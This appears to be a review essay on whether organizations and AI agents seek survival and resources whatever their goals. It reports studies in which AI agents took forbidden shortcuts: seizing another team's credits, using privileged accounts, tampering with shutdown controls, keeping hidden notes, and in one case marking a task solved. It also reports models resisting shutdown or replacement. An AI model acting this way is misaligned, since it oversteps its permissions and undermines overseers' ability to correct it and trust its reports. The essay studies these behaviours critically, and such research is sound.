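However, real choices nearly always close off some options while opening others. Tarsney proves that when they do, no general ranking by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each.

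| Agent | Expected value if it can rule out one outcome | Expected value if it can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The two agents want different kinds of power, so an observer who doesn't know their goals can't say which position they will prefer.

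The difficulty largely goes away if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be attractive for almost any goal, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. Where there are many comparable agents, and pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things they want, Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict relatively little. Hospitals and companies are in this position, and so, for now, are most AI agents. For them, the thesis should therefore be better at predicting the pursuit of means that are easy to secure and uncontested, such as keeping a working login, than of contested ones, such as a larger share of the market.

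### How much power, and whose goals

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that certain means would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue those means, and that agents will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the leading defences of the thesis don't establish the third. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without trying to destroy every competitor.

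If many agents pursue the same means to some degree, that is enough to explain why they are similar. Two charities that both build moderate reserves are alike in that respect, whatever they would refuse to do for larger ones. Much of Thorstad's case can therefore succeed without affecting this explanation, but two of his objections to Turner and colleagues do affect it.

One objection is about what counts as an outcome. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can only do harmless things like counting sheep. By the same counting argument, most goals are now best served by going to Dreamland and staying there. In the four-outcome example, splitting A into seven ways of counting sheep would cut the hub's share from 3/4 to 3/10. A sensible agent would presumably treat all seven as the same. But then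 the number of states doesn't determine what an agent will do, whether the alternative is Dreamland or shutdown.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of it. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but this hardly shows that he was lucky to turn out as he did. The same may be true of an AI agent that developers have trained with reasonable care. He adds that language models already grasp what people mean by a goal. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it said no. Such an answer is fairly weak evidence about what an agent built on the model would do.

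Defenders have a good reply to both objections: they can consider the goals that agents actually have instead of random ones. Nearly every task that a company gives a coding agent requires computing time and access to files, and nearly every hospital needs cash. Nobody has to count states or rearrange values to see this. But mathematics alone could then no longer establish the thesis. Defenders would have to show that each means serves the goals in question and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

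### What only instrumental pressure predicts

Instrumental pressure is the only one of the five mechanisms that doesn't depend on some connection between agents, such as a shared market, a common funder or the same base model. It should make agents behave alike even if they have different goals, different training and no contact, provided that the same means is useful to each of them. The similarity should disappear when the means stops being useful.

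A test could use two agents with different tasks, built on models with as little training data in common as possible, each in its own copy of a simulated market. If both save credits, the researcher then makes unspent credits expire every night and tells the agents. If they were saving because credits would help with later work, both should stop. An agent that keeps saving is more likely to be following a habit from its training or a standing instruction.

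Selection and instrumental pressure also differ in timing. Selection could end useless saving, but only as agents that don't save replaced those that do. Under instrumental pressure, the same agent should stop saving as soon as it understands the new rule. An agent whose task ends before nightfall never had a use for tomorrow's credits, so it should not have been saving even before the rule.

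## Whether organizations and AI agents seek survival and resources whatever their goal

An organization that sought to survive only to serve its mission would have no reason to continue once it had completed that mission. Most missions, such as treating the sick, never end, so there are few cases to examine. The best known is an American charity that helped to defeat polio.

### After the mission is complete

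Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938, and thousands of volunteers joined its campaign, according to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*. The charity, renamed the March of Dimes in 1979, mainly paid for vaccine research in its first 17 years. In April 1955 its head, Basil O'Connor, announced that the Salk vaccine had succeeded. A speaker in a Columbia University oral history recalls that O'Connor was then considering mental health as the next cause. The charity chose arthritis and birth defects instead, and the speaker did not know why.

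*The Volunteers*, a 1957 book by the sociologist David Sills, made the charity a standard example of *goal succession*, in which an organization meets its goal and adopts another.

The case fits Bostrom's list of shared means badly. He thinks most agents have reason to keep their final goals, but the charity changed its goal and kept itself going. O'Connor and the volunteers may have had a broader aim all along, such as protecting children's health, which a national fundraising network also served. Survival would then still have been a means. Or staff and volunteers may have valued the charity for their own reasons, such as salaries, friendships and pride in the work. This case alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

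A related idea is *goal displacement*, in which people come to treat a means as an end. Robert Michels described it in 1911 in Europe's socialist parties, above all the German one. Party leaders depended on the organization for their income and status, and they grew wary of anything that might endanger it, including the revolution it was supposed to bring about. In 1940 Robert Merton described a smaller version in offices, where officials trained to follow rules keep following them even when the rules obstruct the service the officials are supposed to provide.

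Goal displacement could make organizations with different missions behave alike, since a party, a charity and a licensing office might all end up protecting their budgets. But it differs from instrumental pressure, because an organization that has come to value saving for its own sake will keep saving even when the money no longer helps its mission.

Some organizations close when their work is done. Freedom to Marry, which campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States, closed in early 2016, less than a year after the Supreme Court ruled in its favour. It closed even though its staff had jobs to lose and its donor list could have been used for another cause. Nobody seems to know how common such closures are, and they are easy to overlook because closed organizations are no longer there to study.

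### Securing resources

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out *resource dependence theory*, the leading account of how organizations secure what they need. The theory starts from the fact that every organization relies on others for things such as money, materials and official approval. Its idea of power comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who held that A has power over B if A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere. Davis and Cobb's *Resource Dependence Theory* (2009) gives the example of General Motors, which relied on Fisher Body for car bodies that few others could supply in volume. Fisher relied on General Motors as its main customer, so each had power over the other.

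Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a resource's importance to an organization depends on whether the organization could keep functioning without it, not on how much the resource costs. A hospital's operating licence may be a tiny part of its budget, but the hospital can't open without one.

Davis and Cobb reduce the theory to advice for top managers: choose the least constraining arrangement that will limit uncertainty and dependence and leave you as free as possible. Finding a second supplier constrains a company very little. Joining a trade association constrains it slightly more, and forming an alliance or joint venture constrains it more still. A company can also offer a seat on its board to someone from the organization it depends on, which gives that organization a stake in the company's survival. Buying the other organization outright is the most constraining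 option.

According to Davis and Cobb, the people who run an organization want it to survive and want more autonomy for themselves, and they will often put power ahead of profit. This resembles the instrumental thesis, since the managers of a shipping company and a college would both look for secure funds. But it also suggests another explanation, that managers everywhere share the final goal of keeping their own power. If so, their similar conduct doesn't show that different final goals call for the same means. Nienhüser reads the theory this way, arguing that the people in control value efficiency mainly because it helps them stay in control.

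### How well the theory predicts what organizations do

Nienhüser judged the theory well confirmed. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, examined 1,772 articles that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book and found that only 88, about one in twenty, tested its arguments. More than 1,400 cited the book without engaging with it. The tests broadly supported the theory, except for its predictions about which companies share board members.

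Drees and Heugens, in *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, measured how strong the effects are. Their accepted manuscript combines 147 studies, and the abstract of the version that Drees and Heugens published gives the number as 157. The manuscript reports these average correlations:

| Arrangement | Correlation with depending on others for resources | Correlation with the organization's autonomy |
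|---|---|---|
| Shared board members | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Alliances | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Joint ventures | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Bringing supply in-house | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Nearly all of these correlations are statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts. Drees and Heugens call them small, but point out that other broad theories of organizations do about as well. A correlation of 0.17 means that dependence accounts for about 3% of the variation in shared board members, and 0.08 means less than 1%.

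They found a positive correlation of 0.15 between dependence and autonomy, although Pfeffer and Salancik expected dependence to reduce an organization's autonomy. Loose measurement may partly explain this, because the combined studies measured autonomy in ways as different as cash in hand, independence from government and whether professional managers had replaced the founder.

Davis and Cobb find weaknesses in the early evidence. Pfeffer and Salancik compared industries, not individual organizations, and a pattern among industries may not hold for the companies within them. For example, Pfeffer and Salancik found that competitors shared directors more often in concentrated industries, although American law has forbidden competitors from sharing directors since 1914. The statistics had probably grouped makers of drugs, perfume and paint as one industry, so the companies counted as competitors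 were not really competing.

The tactics have also changed a great deal. By the 1990s companies rarely shared directors with their major suppliers, because executives tended to think a supplier should not sit on a board whose members owe loyalty to the company. Many companies diversified in the 1960s and 1970s, partly for security, but this could endanger them in the 1980s, when many of them lost their independence in takeovers.

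Changes in the law provide some better evidence that organizations look for new means to the same end. Drees and Heugens found that dependence predicted alliances, joint ventures and shared directors more strongly after the American government issued new merger guidelines in 1992. The link between dependence and mergers did not detectably weaken, so they overstate this shift when they describe organizations in their abstract as fleeing from mergers.

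Most of this research is about companies, and Drees and Heugens measured performance by profit and market value. The research is fairly good evidence that companies try to secure their supplies, but much weaker evidence about whether a charity or a public agency would do so to the same degree.

### Are government agencies immortal?

Public agencies are a useful comparison because they have no owners and rarely go bankrupt. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman listed 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 (85%) still existed in 1973. He concluded that agencies close less often than businesses.

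David Lewis replied in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that Kaufman had compared two dates fifty years apart and so missed every agency that began and ended in between. Lewis followed the agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 62% no longer existed by 1997. Changes in political control were one of the main causes.

The two results are compatible, because Kaufman's agencies had already lasted until 1923, and many new agencies fail early. But neither study measured whether agencies seek survival, since an agency that Congress abolished may have fought hard to stay open, and one that lasted may have done so because nobody tried to close it. The actions of an agency's leaders are better evidence. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board in the late 1970s, argued for deregulating the airlines, which would leave his agency with little to do. The board closed in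 1985. Kahn was an economist with a career elsewhere, so his prospects did not depend on the board the way Michels's party leaders depended on their party.

### Shutdown experiments and ambiguous instructions

It can be hard to establish whether an AI agent seeks survival, even though, unlike an organization's staff, it has no salary or pension to protect. Its training may have given it habits that look like a concern for survival, and researchers can't always tell whether it resisted an instruction or misunderstood one.

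In a 2025 experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, language models were working through a series of maths problems when they were told to let themselves be shut down. Some prevented the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda objected that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. A model trying to obey might have prevented the shutdown because it took the problems to be more important. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko accept that ambiguity and sensitivity to wording can explain much of the behaviour.

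The objection is part of a wider complaint about method. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The early reports were exciting, but they relied on anecdotes and lacked proper controls. When Herbert Terrace closely studied recordings of his chimpanzee's sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it.

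Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute don't dismiss the risk. They ask researchers to include control conditions and to say in advance what would count as evidence. They also note that the text used to train models describes many human schemes for gaining power and resources. A model could therefore copy them whether or not they helped with its task.

### A useful shortcut and a useless one

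Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their experiment partly to avoid these problems. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks in a simulated computer system, such as keeping a team's online services within budget or finishing an analysis before a machine shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included taking another team's credits without approval, using an account with more privileges, interfering with shutdown controls and keeping hidden notes for later sessions.

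They ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the system afterwards, so the main results didn't depend on what the agents said about themselves. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, a count that includes two corrections made by hand.

The table gives the number of runs with a shortcut, out of 210, for each version. The counts are calculated from the total and the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

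| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| As the baseline, but with monitoring | 6 |
| As the baseline, but with vague rules | 14 |
| As the baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

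The best evidence of an instrumental motive comes from the two versions in which the agents had permission, which differed only in whether the shortcut was useful. Agents took the useful shortcut 17 times and the useless one once, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. A model that was just copying stories about power-hungry machines, or collecting credits for their own sake, would be less likely to favor the useful shortcut.

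Agents also took the shortcut more often when they needed it more. When the official procedure worked, they completed almost 99% of tasks, nearly always by that procedure, so even a useful shortcut added little. When the procedure was blocked, they took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 of 210, even though it was forbidden. This was a rise of 15.7 percentage points. Agents still did not take it in more than 80% of the runs where the procedure was blocked, and most of those runs ended with the task unfinished.

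Calling success critical made no difference to whether the agents took the shortcut. If they were weighing the value of success against the downside of breaking a rule, higher stakes should have led some of them to take it. Perhaps they were not weighing the two, or perhaps they did not need the shortcut because the official procedure worked. A version that called success critical and also blocked the official procedure would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

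The vague rules raised the count from 4 to 14, which supports Rajamanoharan and Nanda's point that ambiguity can produce behavior that looks like resistance. Ambiguity can't account for all the shortcuts, since most of them occurred in versions with clear rules.

The headline figure of 5.1% includes the 18 runs in which the agents had permission, so it isn't a rate of disobedience. A closer audit of all 86 cases, done largely by other AI models, found what looked like a deliberate shortcut in 83. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure first. Usually, then, the agent got stuck and looked for another way to finish. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against the user.

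They also ran a small follow-up with two Gemini models from Google on the three tasks where shortcuts had been most common. With the official procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they could finish by reporting the obstacle, the models took it in 4 of 18. We would expect this drop if the models had been using the shortcut to finish the task. But a reminder to report obstacles had the same effect without offering any new way to complete the task, so attention to the rule may have mattered as much as the incentive.

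This is good evidence that some agents choose a means because it is useful for their task, but weaker evidence that agents with different goals choose the *same* means. The seven tasks had seven different shortcuts, and three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. Several shortcuts, such as moving credits or interfering with shutdown controls, were close to seeking the resources and survival on Bostrom's list, while others were just quick ways to finish the task.

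### How the tendency changes during training

If training makes a model better at pursuing goals, it might also make the model show more interest in survival and resources. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examines this in OLMo-3, whose developers released copies saved at many points during training.

Developers trained OLMo-3 on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model attempted problems in subjects such as maths and coding, and a program checked the results. Training then made the kinds of output that succeeded more likely.

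Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 saved copies of the smaller model the same 76 written scenarios. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed behavior such as avoiding shutdown, acquiring computing resources or deceiving people.

| Stage of training | Answers that the judge counted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After pairs of answers | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
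| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The evidence for the later fall is stronger than for the early rise, because the intervals for step 200 and the final model are far apart. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and from step 50 to step 450 the rate moved between 34% and 46% with no steady trend. The peak at step 200 may be partly chance, and the measurement was also weakest there. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at that step, compared with 88% for the final model.

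For a larger version of OLMo-3, the rate fell from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% in the final model. The intervals overlap, and Alparslan and colleagues did not test the copies from the stages in between.

They suggest that training on checked maths and code gives a model little incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, and so may narrow what it says. That fits the instrumental thesis reasonably well, because resources and survival would not help the model solve the problems it was trained on. Another possible explanation is that the experiment limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If later copies reasoned at greater length, the judge may have seen fewer finished plans.

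These were written answers to invented situations, so they may include plans the model would never carry out and omit ones it would. Some of the scenarios also invited the conduct they were meant to detect. One contained a request to include any steps that humans might not immediately notice.

### Reluctance to be replaced

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,000 scenarios in which an organization must choose between keeping its AI system and replacing it with a candidate that has slightly better test scores. Each model received every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate.

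The researchers counted a *self-preservation* result when a model recommended keeping the old system while playing it, but switching to the new system while playing that one. The scores were the same both times, so only the role or random variation could explain the reversal. Among 23 models, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40% for 13 of them.

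Some of these reversals could have occurred because models promoted themselves when playing the candidate. Migliarini and colleagues therefore also asked the models to judge as outsiders. The models usually made the same decision whether they played the candidate or an outsider, but often made a different one when they played the system in use, especially the models with the highest rates. This suggests that reluctance to be replaced caused more of the effect than self-promotion did.

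The wording of the scenario mattered too, as tests on two versions of the Qwen3-30B model showed.

| Added to the instructions | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a further-trained version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
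| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's results varied widely between runs even with nothing added, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so only its largest change deserves much weight. The standard version's results varied less. Migliarini and colleagues take the remaining 32.1% as a sign that self-preservation is a robust objective that competes with instructions. That seems too strong, because a model that follows instructions poorly would produce the same result.

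It isn't clear that instrumental pressure would produce this reluctance. If a model's goal is to serve the company well, it should recommend its own replacement by a system that would serve the company better. Its survival is a useful means only if nobody else will pursue the goal equally well. A model that defends its place against a better successor is either more like Michels's party leaders than Omohundro's chess robot, or acting out the role its instructions gave it.

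The models resisted replacement less when the successor was a further-trained version of the same model. This fits the instrumental account somewhat better, since such a successor might be expected to keep the same goals. But the models may also have learned from ordinary writing about software that upgrades within a product line are easier.

A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real product names and published test scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores.

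### Identical settings and very different models

In *Instrumental Choices*, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs and accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2%, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, never took it. All ten had the same tasks, tools and shortcuts, so how useful a means is can't be enough to explain which agents will pursue it.

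General ability doesn't explain the differences well either. In the replacement tests, the rate was 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 61.3% for its successor, GPT-5.2, although both did well on a hard science exam. Migliarini and colleagues found high rates among both weak and strong models. These results count against any version of the instrumental thesis in which capable agents pursue survival and resources regardless of how their developers trained them.

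They count much less against the versions that Omohundro and Bostrom defended. Omohundro expected the tendencies to appear unless something counteracted them, and developers put much effort into training models to follow instructions. In one budget task where the official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits and marked the problem as solved. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. Two explanations fit GPT-5.5's behaviour equally well. It may have identified the credits as useful but given more weight to the rule. Or its goal may have been to finish the task within the rules, in which case the forbidden credits were never a means to that goal.

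Comparing different models also doesn't directly test a claim about different goals. To do that, a researcher would need to give one model many unrelated goals that the same means could serve. If the model sought extra computing time for all of them, and stopped seeking it whenever it was no use, the thesis would have much better support than it has now.

The two Gemini models come from one developer, so their similarity may reflect shared training. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues rightly avoid drawing a general conclusion about the family from only two models, and their estimate of the gap between these two and the rest ranges from about 3 to 28 percentage points.

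## Competition and selection in a shared market

Selection can leave a market full of organizations that are good at securing money, even if none of them set out to survive. Organizations can also adapt to the same prices and rivals. Both processes can make the organizations in a market more alike, and neither requires a shared mission or a means that is useful everywhere.

### Closing down or changing course

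Suppose a region has 100 hospitals, and half of them run a psychiatric unit that loses money. Ten years later 80 hospitals remain, and 30 of those (37.5%) run such a unit. Perhaps the 20 hospitals that closed all had units and no other hospital changed anything. Or perhaps ten hospitals with units and ten without them closed, and ten of the survivors then shut their units. If no new hospitals open, the change in the share splits into two parts:

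$$\bar z_1-\bar z_0=\underbrace{(\bar z_0^{S}-\bar z_0)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{(\bar z_1-\bar z_0^{S})}_{\text{adaptation}}$$

Here $\bar z_0$ is the share of all hospitals that have a unit at the start, $\bar z_0^{S}$ is the starting share among hospitals that survive, and $\bar z_1$ is the survivors' share at the end. The whole fall of 12.5 points is selection if only hospitals with units closed, and adaptation if hospitals with and without units closed at the same rate. A survey at the end of the ten years would give the same result in both cases.

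Organizational ecologists therefore try to follow every organization in a population from founding to closure. *Identities, Genres, and Organizational Forms* (Hsu and Hannan, 2005) reports that careful archival searches often turn up hundreds of organizations missing from published lists.

In their 1977 article *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, Hannan and Freeman argued that selection deserved more attention because organizations are slow to change. Buildings, machines and specialist staff are hard to put to other uses. Leaders have incomplete information about their own organization and its surroundings. A reorganization threatens some departments immediately, while its benefits are general and come later, so those departments resist. Some options are rarely considered. For example, few research universities with falling student numbers would think of giving up teaching.

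Change can also be dangerous. Hsu and Hannan describe a study of young technology companies in Silicon Valley. Companies that changed their basic model of employment had three times the risk of failure of those that didn't. Companies already in trouble may be more likely to make such a change, so the change may not account for the whole difference.

In *Research*, a summary of his own work, Hannan applies the claim about slow change only to organizations' core features. A hospital can admit different patients or buy a scanner without changing its core features. The theory therefore allows for considerable adaptation over a few years, even if the replacement of organizations matters more over centuries.

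### A new payment in California

*Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) uses a change in public payments to compare hospitals with different owners. In late 1990 California created a programme that paid extra to hospitals with many poor patients. A hospital qualified if Medicaid and uninsured patients accounted for at least 25% of its costs. In the following year it received between $240 and $1,052 extra for each day of care it gave a Medicaid patient. A typical hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million by attracting a few more poor patients. Uninsured patients counted towards the 25% but brought no daily payment, so Medicaid patients were much more profitable.

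Duggan tested three explanations for why the types of hospital behave differently. If the rule against distributing profits causes the difference, nonprofits should pursue the money less eagerly than for-profits. If nonprofit managers are more altruistic, they should spend more of a windfall on care for the poor. If the difference comes from whether a hospital can keep what it earns, public hospitals should differ from both kinds of private hospital, because a county can cut its hospital's subsidy when other income rises.

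Private hospitals sought out the Medicaid patients. Public hospitals treated more than 42% of the state's Medicaid patients before the programme and 29% five years later, while their share of uninsured patients rose from 38% to 48%. Among hospitals above the threshold or slightly below it, where the incentive was strongest, Duggan found no detectable difference between how nonprofits and for-profits responded.

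| | Nonprofit | For-profit | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the incentive | Admitted more Medicaid patients | Admitted more Medicaid patients | No detectable response |
| Change in net worth for every $100 received | $85 | $100 | No significant change |
| Where most of the money went | Financial assets | Financial assets | Local governments, which cut subsidies by about $100 |

The gap between $85 and $100 is not statistically significant. Neither kind of private hospital detectably increased its spending on buildings and equipment.

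Selection can explain very little of this. Duggan studied 397 hospitals that operated from 1987 through 1995, and only about 7% changed their type of owner. Mostly, the same hospitals with the same owners began taking different patients soon after the price changed.

Two kinds of private hospital with different missions both built up financial assets, but this doesn't by itself show a universal drive for resources. These hospitals presumably wanted money before 1990 too, when they left many more Medicaid patients to public hospitals, and they continued to avoid the uninsured afterward. Their behavior changed when one kind of patient became worth more. Public hospitals had plenty of uses for money and still didn't respond, which counts against any drive that operates regardless of circumstances.

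Bostrom's thesis holds up better, because money that the county will take back isn't a useful means to anything. Duggan's results are compatible with the thesis but don't require it, because the payment rules and the right to keep the money explain which hospitals responded, when, and which patients they sought.

Duggan concludes that managers of nonprofit hospitals are no more altruistic than those of for-profit ones. That seems too strong, since a nonprofit might have been saving for a clinic to build after the study ended. Public hospitals also don't always lose the extra money. *The Impact of the Affordable Care Act* (2019) covers a later expansion of public insurance in California. Much of the federal money replaced local spending, but hospital profits still rose, and government hospitals gained more than the others.

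### Nonprofits with for-profit neighbours

If competition makes organizations behave alike, a nonprofit's behaviour should depend on its competitors. In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan returned to the California programme and found that nonprofits responded more strongly to it in areas with many for-profits. He thinks stronger competition is the likely reason, and he rules out differences in the nonprofits' financial constraints as an explanation.

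*What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, a 2007 working paper by Horwitz and Nichols, examined the same question across the United States and was published in 2009 as *Hospital ownership and medical services*. It covers 45 services at urban general hospitals from 1988 to 2005. They compared markets where for-profits had more than 15% of admissions with markets where they had less than 10%, giving nearby hospitals more weight, and adjusted for hospital size, teaching status and many characteristics of the local population.

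| Service | Usual profitability | How much likelier nonprofits were to offer it where for-profits were common |
|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery | Profitable | 4.8 percentage points more |
| MRI scans | Profitable | 5.8 points more |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | Unprofitable | 5.9 points less |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Unprofitable | 6.0 points less |

Home health care is an especially useful case because its profitability changed. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, made it profitable from about 1993 to 1997, and then Congress reduced the payments. Nonprofits with many for-profits nearby were more likely than other nonprofits to offer it when it was profitable, and the difference disappeared after 1998.

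Competition can make a nonprofit behave more like a for-profit even if it still cares about its mission. Suppose a nonprofit hospital makes $10 million a year from heart surgery and spends it on psychiatric emergencies. A for-profit hospital then opens nearby and takes half of the heart patients and half of the surplus. The nonprofit must now cut psychiatry or find other profitable work, and either change makes it more like the for-profit.

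Horwitz and Nichols favour this kind of explanation. Nonprofits offered fewer unprofitable services where for-profits were common, but they should have offered more if they were trying to fill gaps in local care. And if they all sought profit as for-profits do, their neighbours' ownership shouldn't have affected which services they offered.

The study can't establish cause, because for-profits may choose places where profitable services are already in demand. For-profits' own services varied little between the two kinds of market, which weakens that explanation somewhat. But almost none of the results were significant when the analysis covered only changes within cities over time. Horwitz and Nichols suggest that for-profits' share of a city's market may change too little from year to year to reveal an effect.

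Hospitals also still differ after adapting to their market. Horwitz and Nichols (2011), in *Rural Hospital Ownership*, found that rural nonprofits responded less than for-profits to changes in profitability, unlike the nonprofits in Duggan's California study. Horwitz (2005), in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, concluded that differing objectives explained the differences in services between ownership types better than the cost of capital did. A shared market may limit what hospitals can afford but still leave them some choice within those limits.

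Selection between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals has been weak. Nonprofits made up 64.5% of urban general hospitals in 1988 and 65.2% in 2005, while for-profits rose from 17.6% to 19.2%. Horwitz and Nichols point out that many hospitals are slow to close even when they lose money.

Public hospitals have fared worse. According to Stanford FSI's *Study: When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*, public control of American hospitals fell by 42% from 1983 to 2019, as hospitals closed or private owners took them over. Newly privatized hospitals then admitted 8.5% fewer patients. A takeover involves both selection and adaptation, since a private owner replaces a public one and the hospital adapts to its new owner.

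### A freight market run by AI agents

AI agents may already be alike when they enter a market. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a market in which 50 agents chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. Each agent acted for a company with goods to ship. In most runs all 50 agents used the same model, from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but they had different priorities. Ten put cost first, ten reliability, ten capacity and ten a suitable specialty, while the other ten weighed everything evenly.

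Each agent ranked three carriers, and its load went to the first with enough room. Carriers then changed their prices by a fixed rule, within upper and lower limits:

$$p_{t+1}=p_t\,[1+0.1(\pi_t-1)]$$

Here $p_t$ is a carrier's price on day $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the tonnage shippers asked it to carry, divided by its capacity. A carrier asked to carry three times its capacity would raise its price by 20%.

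On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. Given the same set of carriers, agents had the same favourite whichever of the three companies' models they used. The agents had not yet traded or seen one another's choices, so this agreement came from their shared training and instructions, not from competition.

The market then undid much of this concentration. The share of first choices going to the three most popular carriers fell from 79% on the first day to about 42% at the end of the month, on a measure that gives recent days more weight. Random choice would have produced 18%. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the original favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended up with about the same share. They conclude that capacity limits caused choices to spread across carriers, while prices determined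 how quickly this happened.

The final concentration was similar whether agents saw live customer ratings, ratings frozen at the start or each carrier's true reliability. But a carrier's reliability had no effect on whether goods arrived in this simulation, so ratings might matter more in a real market, where reliability does affect delivery.

Competition also made the agents' different priorities more visible. In one run, 37 of the 50 agents began with the same carrier, so they must have come from at least four of the five priority groups. By the last week, agents that put cost first chose carriers with an average unit price of 0.50, while those that put reliability first chose carriers that charged 1.48 and were about twice as reliable. This divergence fits Beckert's point that competition can produce niches as well as similarity.

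As a result, the shippers' average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96. When the display showed agents how much room each carrier had left, the top three carriers' final share was 29% instead of 46%, and the shippers' average gain roughly doubled. Mixing models from the three companies had no clearly detectable effect.

Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day agreement as an upper bound because all the agents' instructions followed the same template. No agent or carrier could leave the market, so all changes after the first day came from adaptation.

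### When similar traders share bad information

In a financial market, agents that agree can move the price they are reacting to. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide each trader's action into a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. Independent remainders tend to cancel out in a large group, but correlated ones don't. With $N$ traders, the variance of the average remainder is:

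$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r)=\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one trader's remainder, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two traders' remainders. Adding traders shrinks only the first term. Ross and colleagues estimated $\sigma^2$ at 0.021 and $\rho\sigma^2$ at 0.010. With those values, the variance of the average remainder is about 0.011 for ten traders and 0.010 for a thousand. If the remainders were independent, it would be 0.0021 for ten and 0.000021 for a thousand.

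To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, and whether the same company had developed both models made no significant difference. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be.

They then simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the asset's true value. In another version, every AI trader also read commentary claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. The average pricing error was then five to seven times as large with only AI traders in the market as with only random traders, which did not read the commentary.

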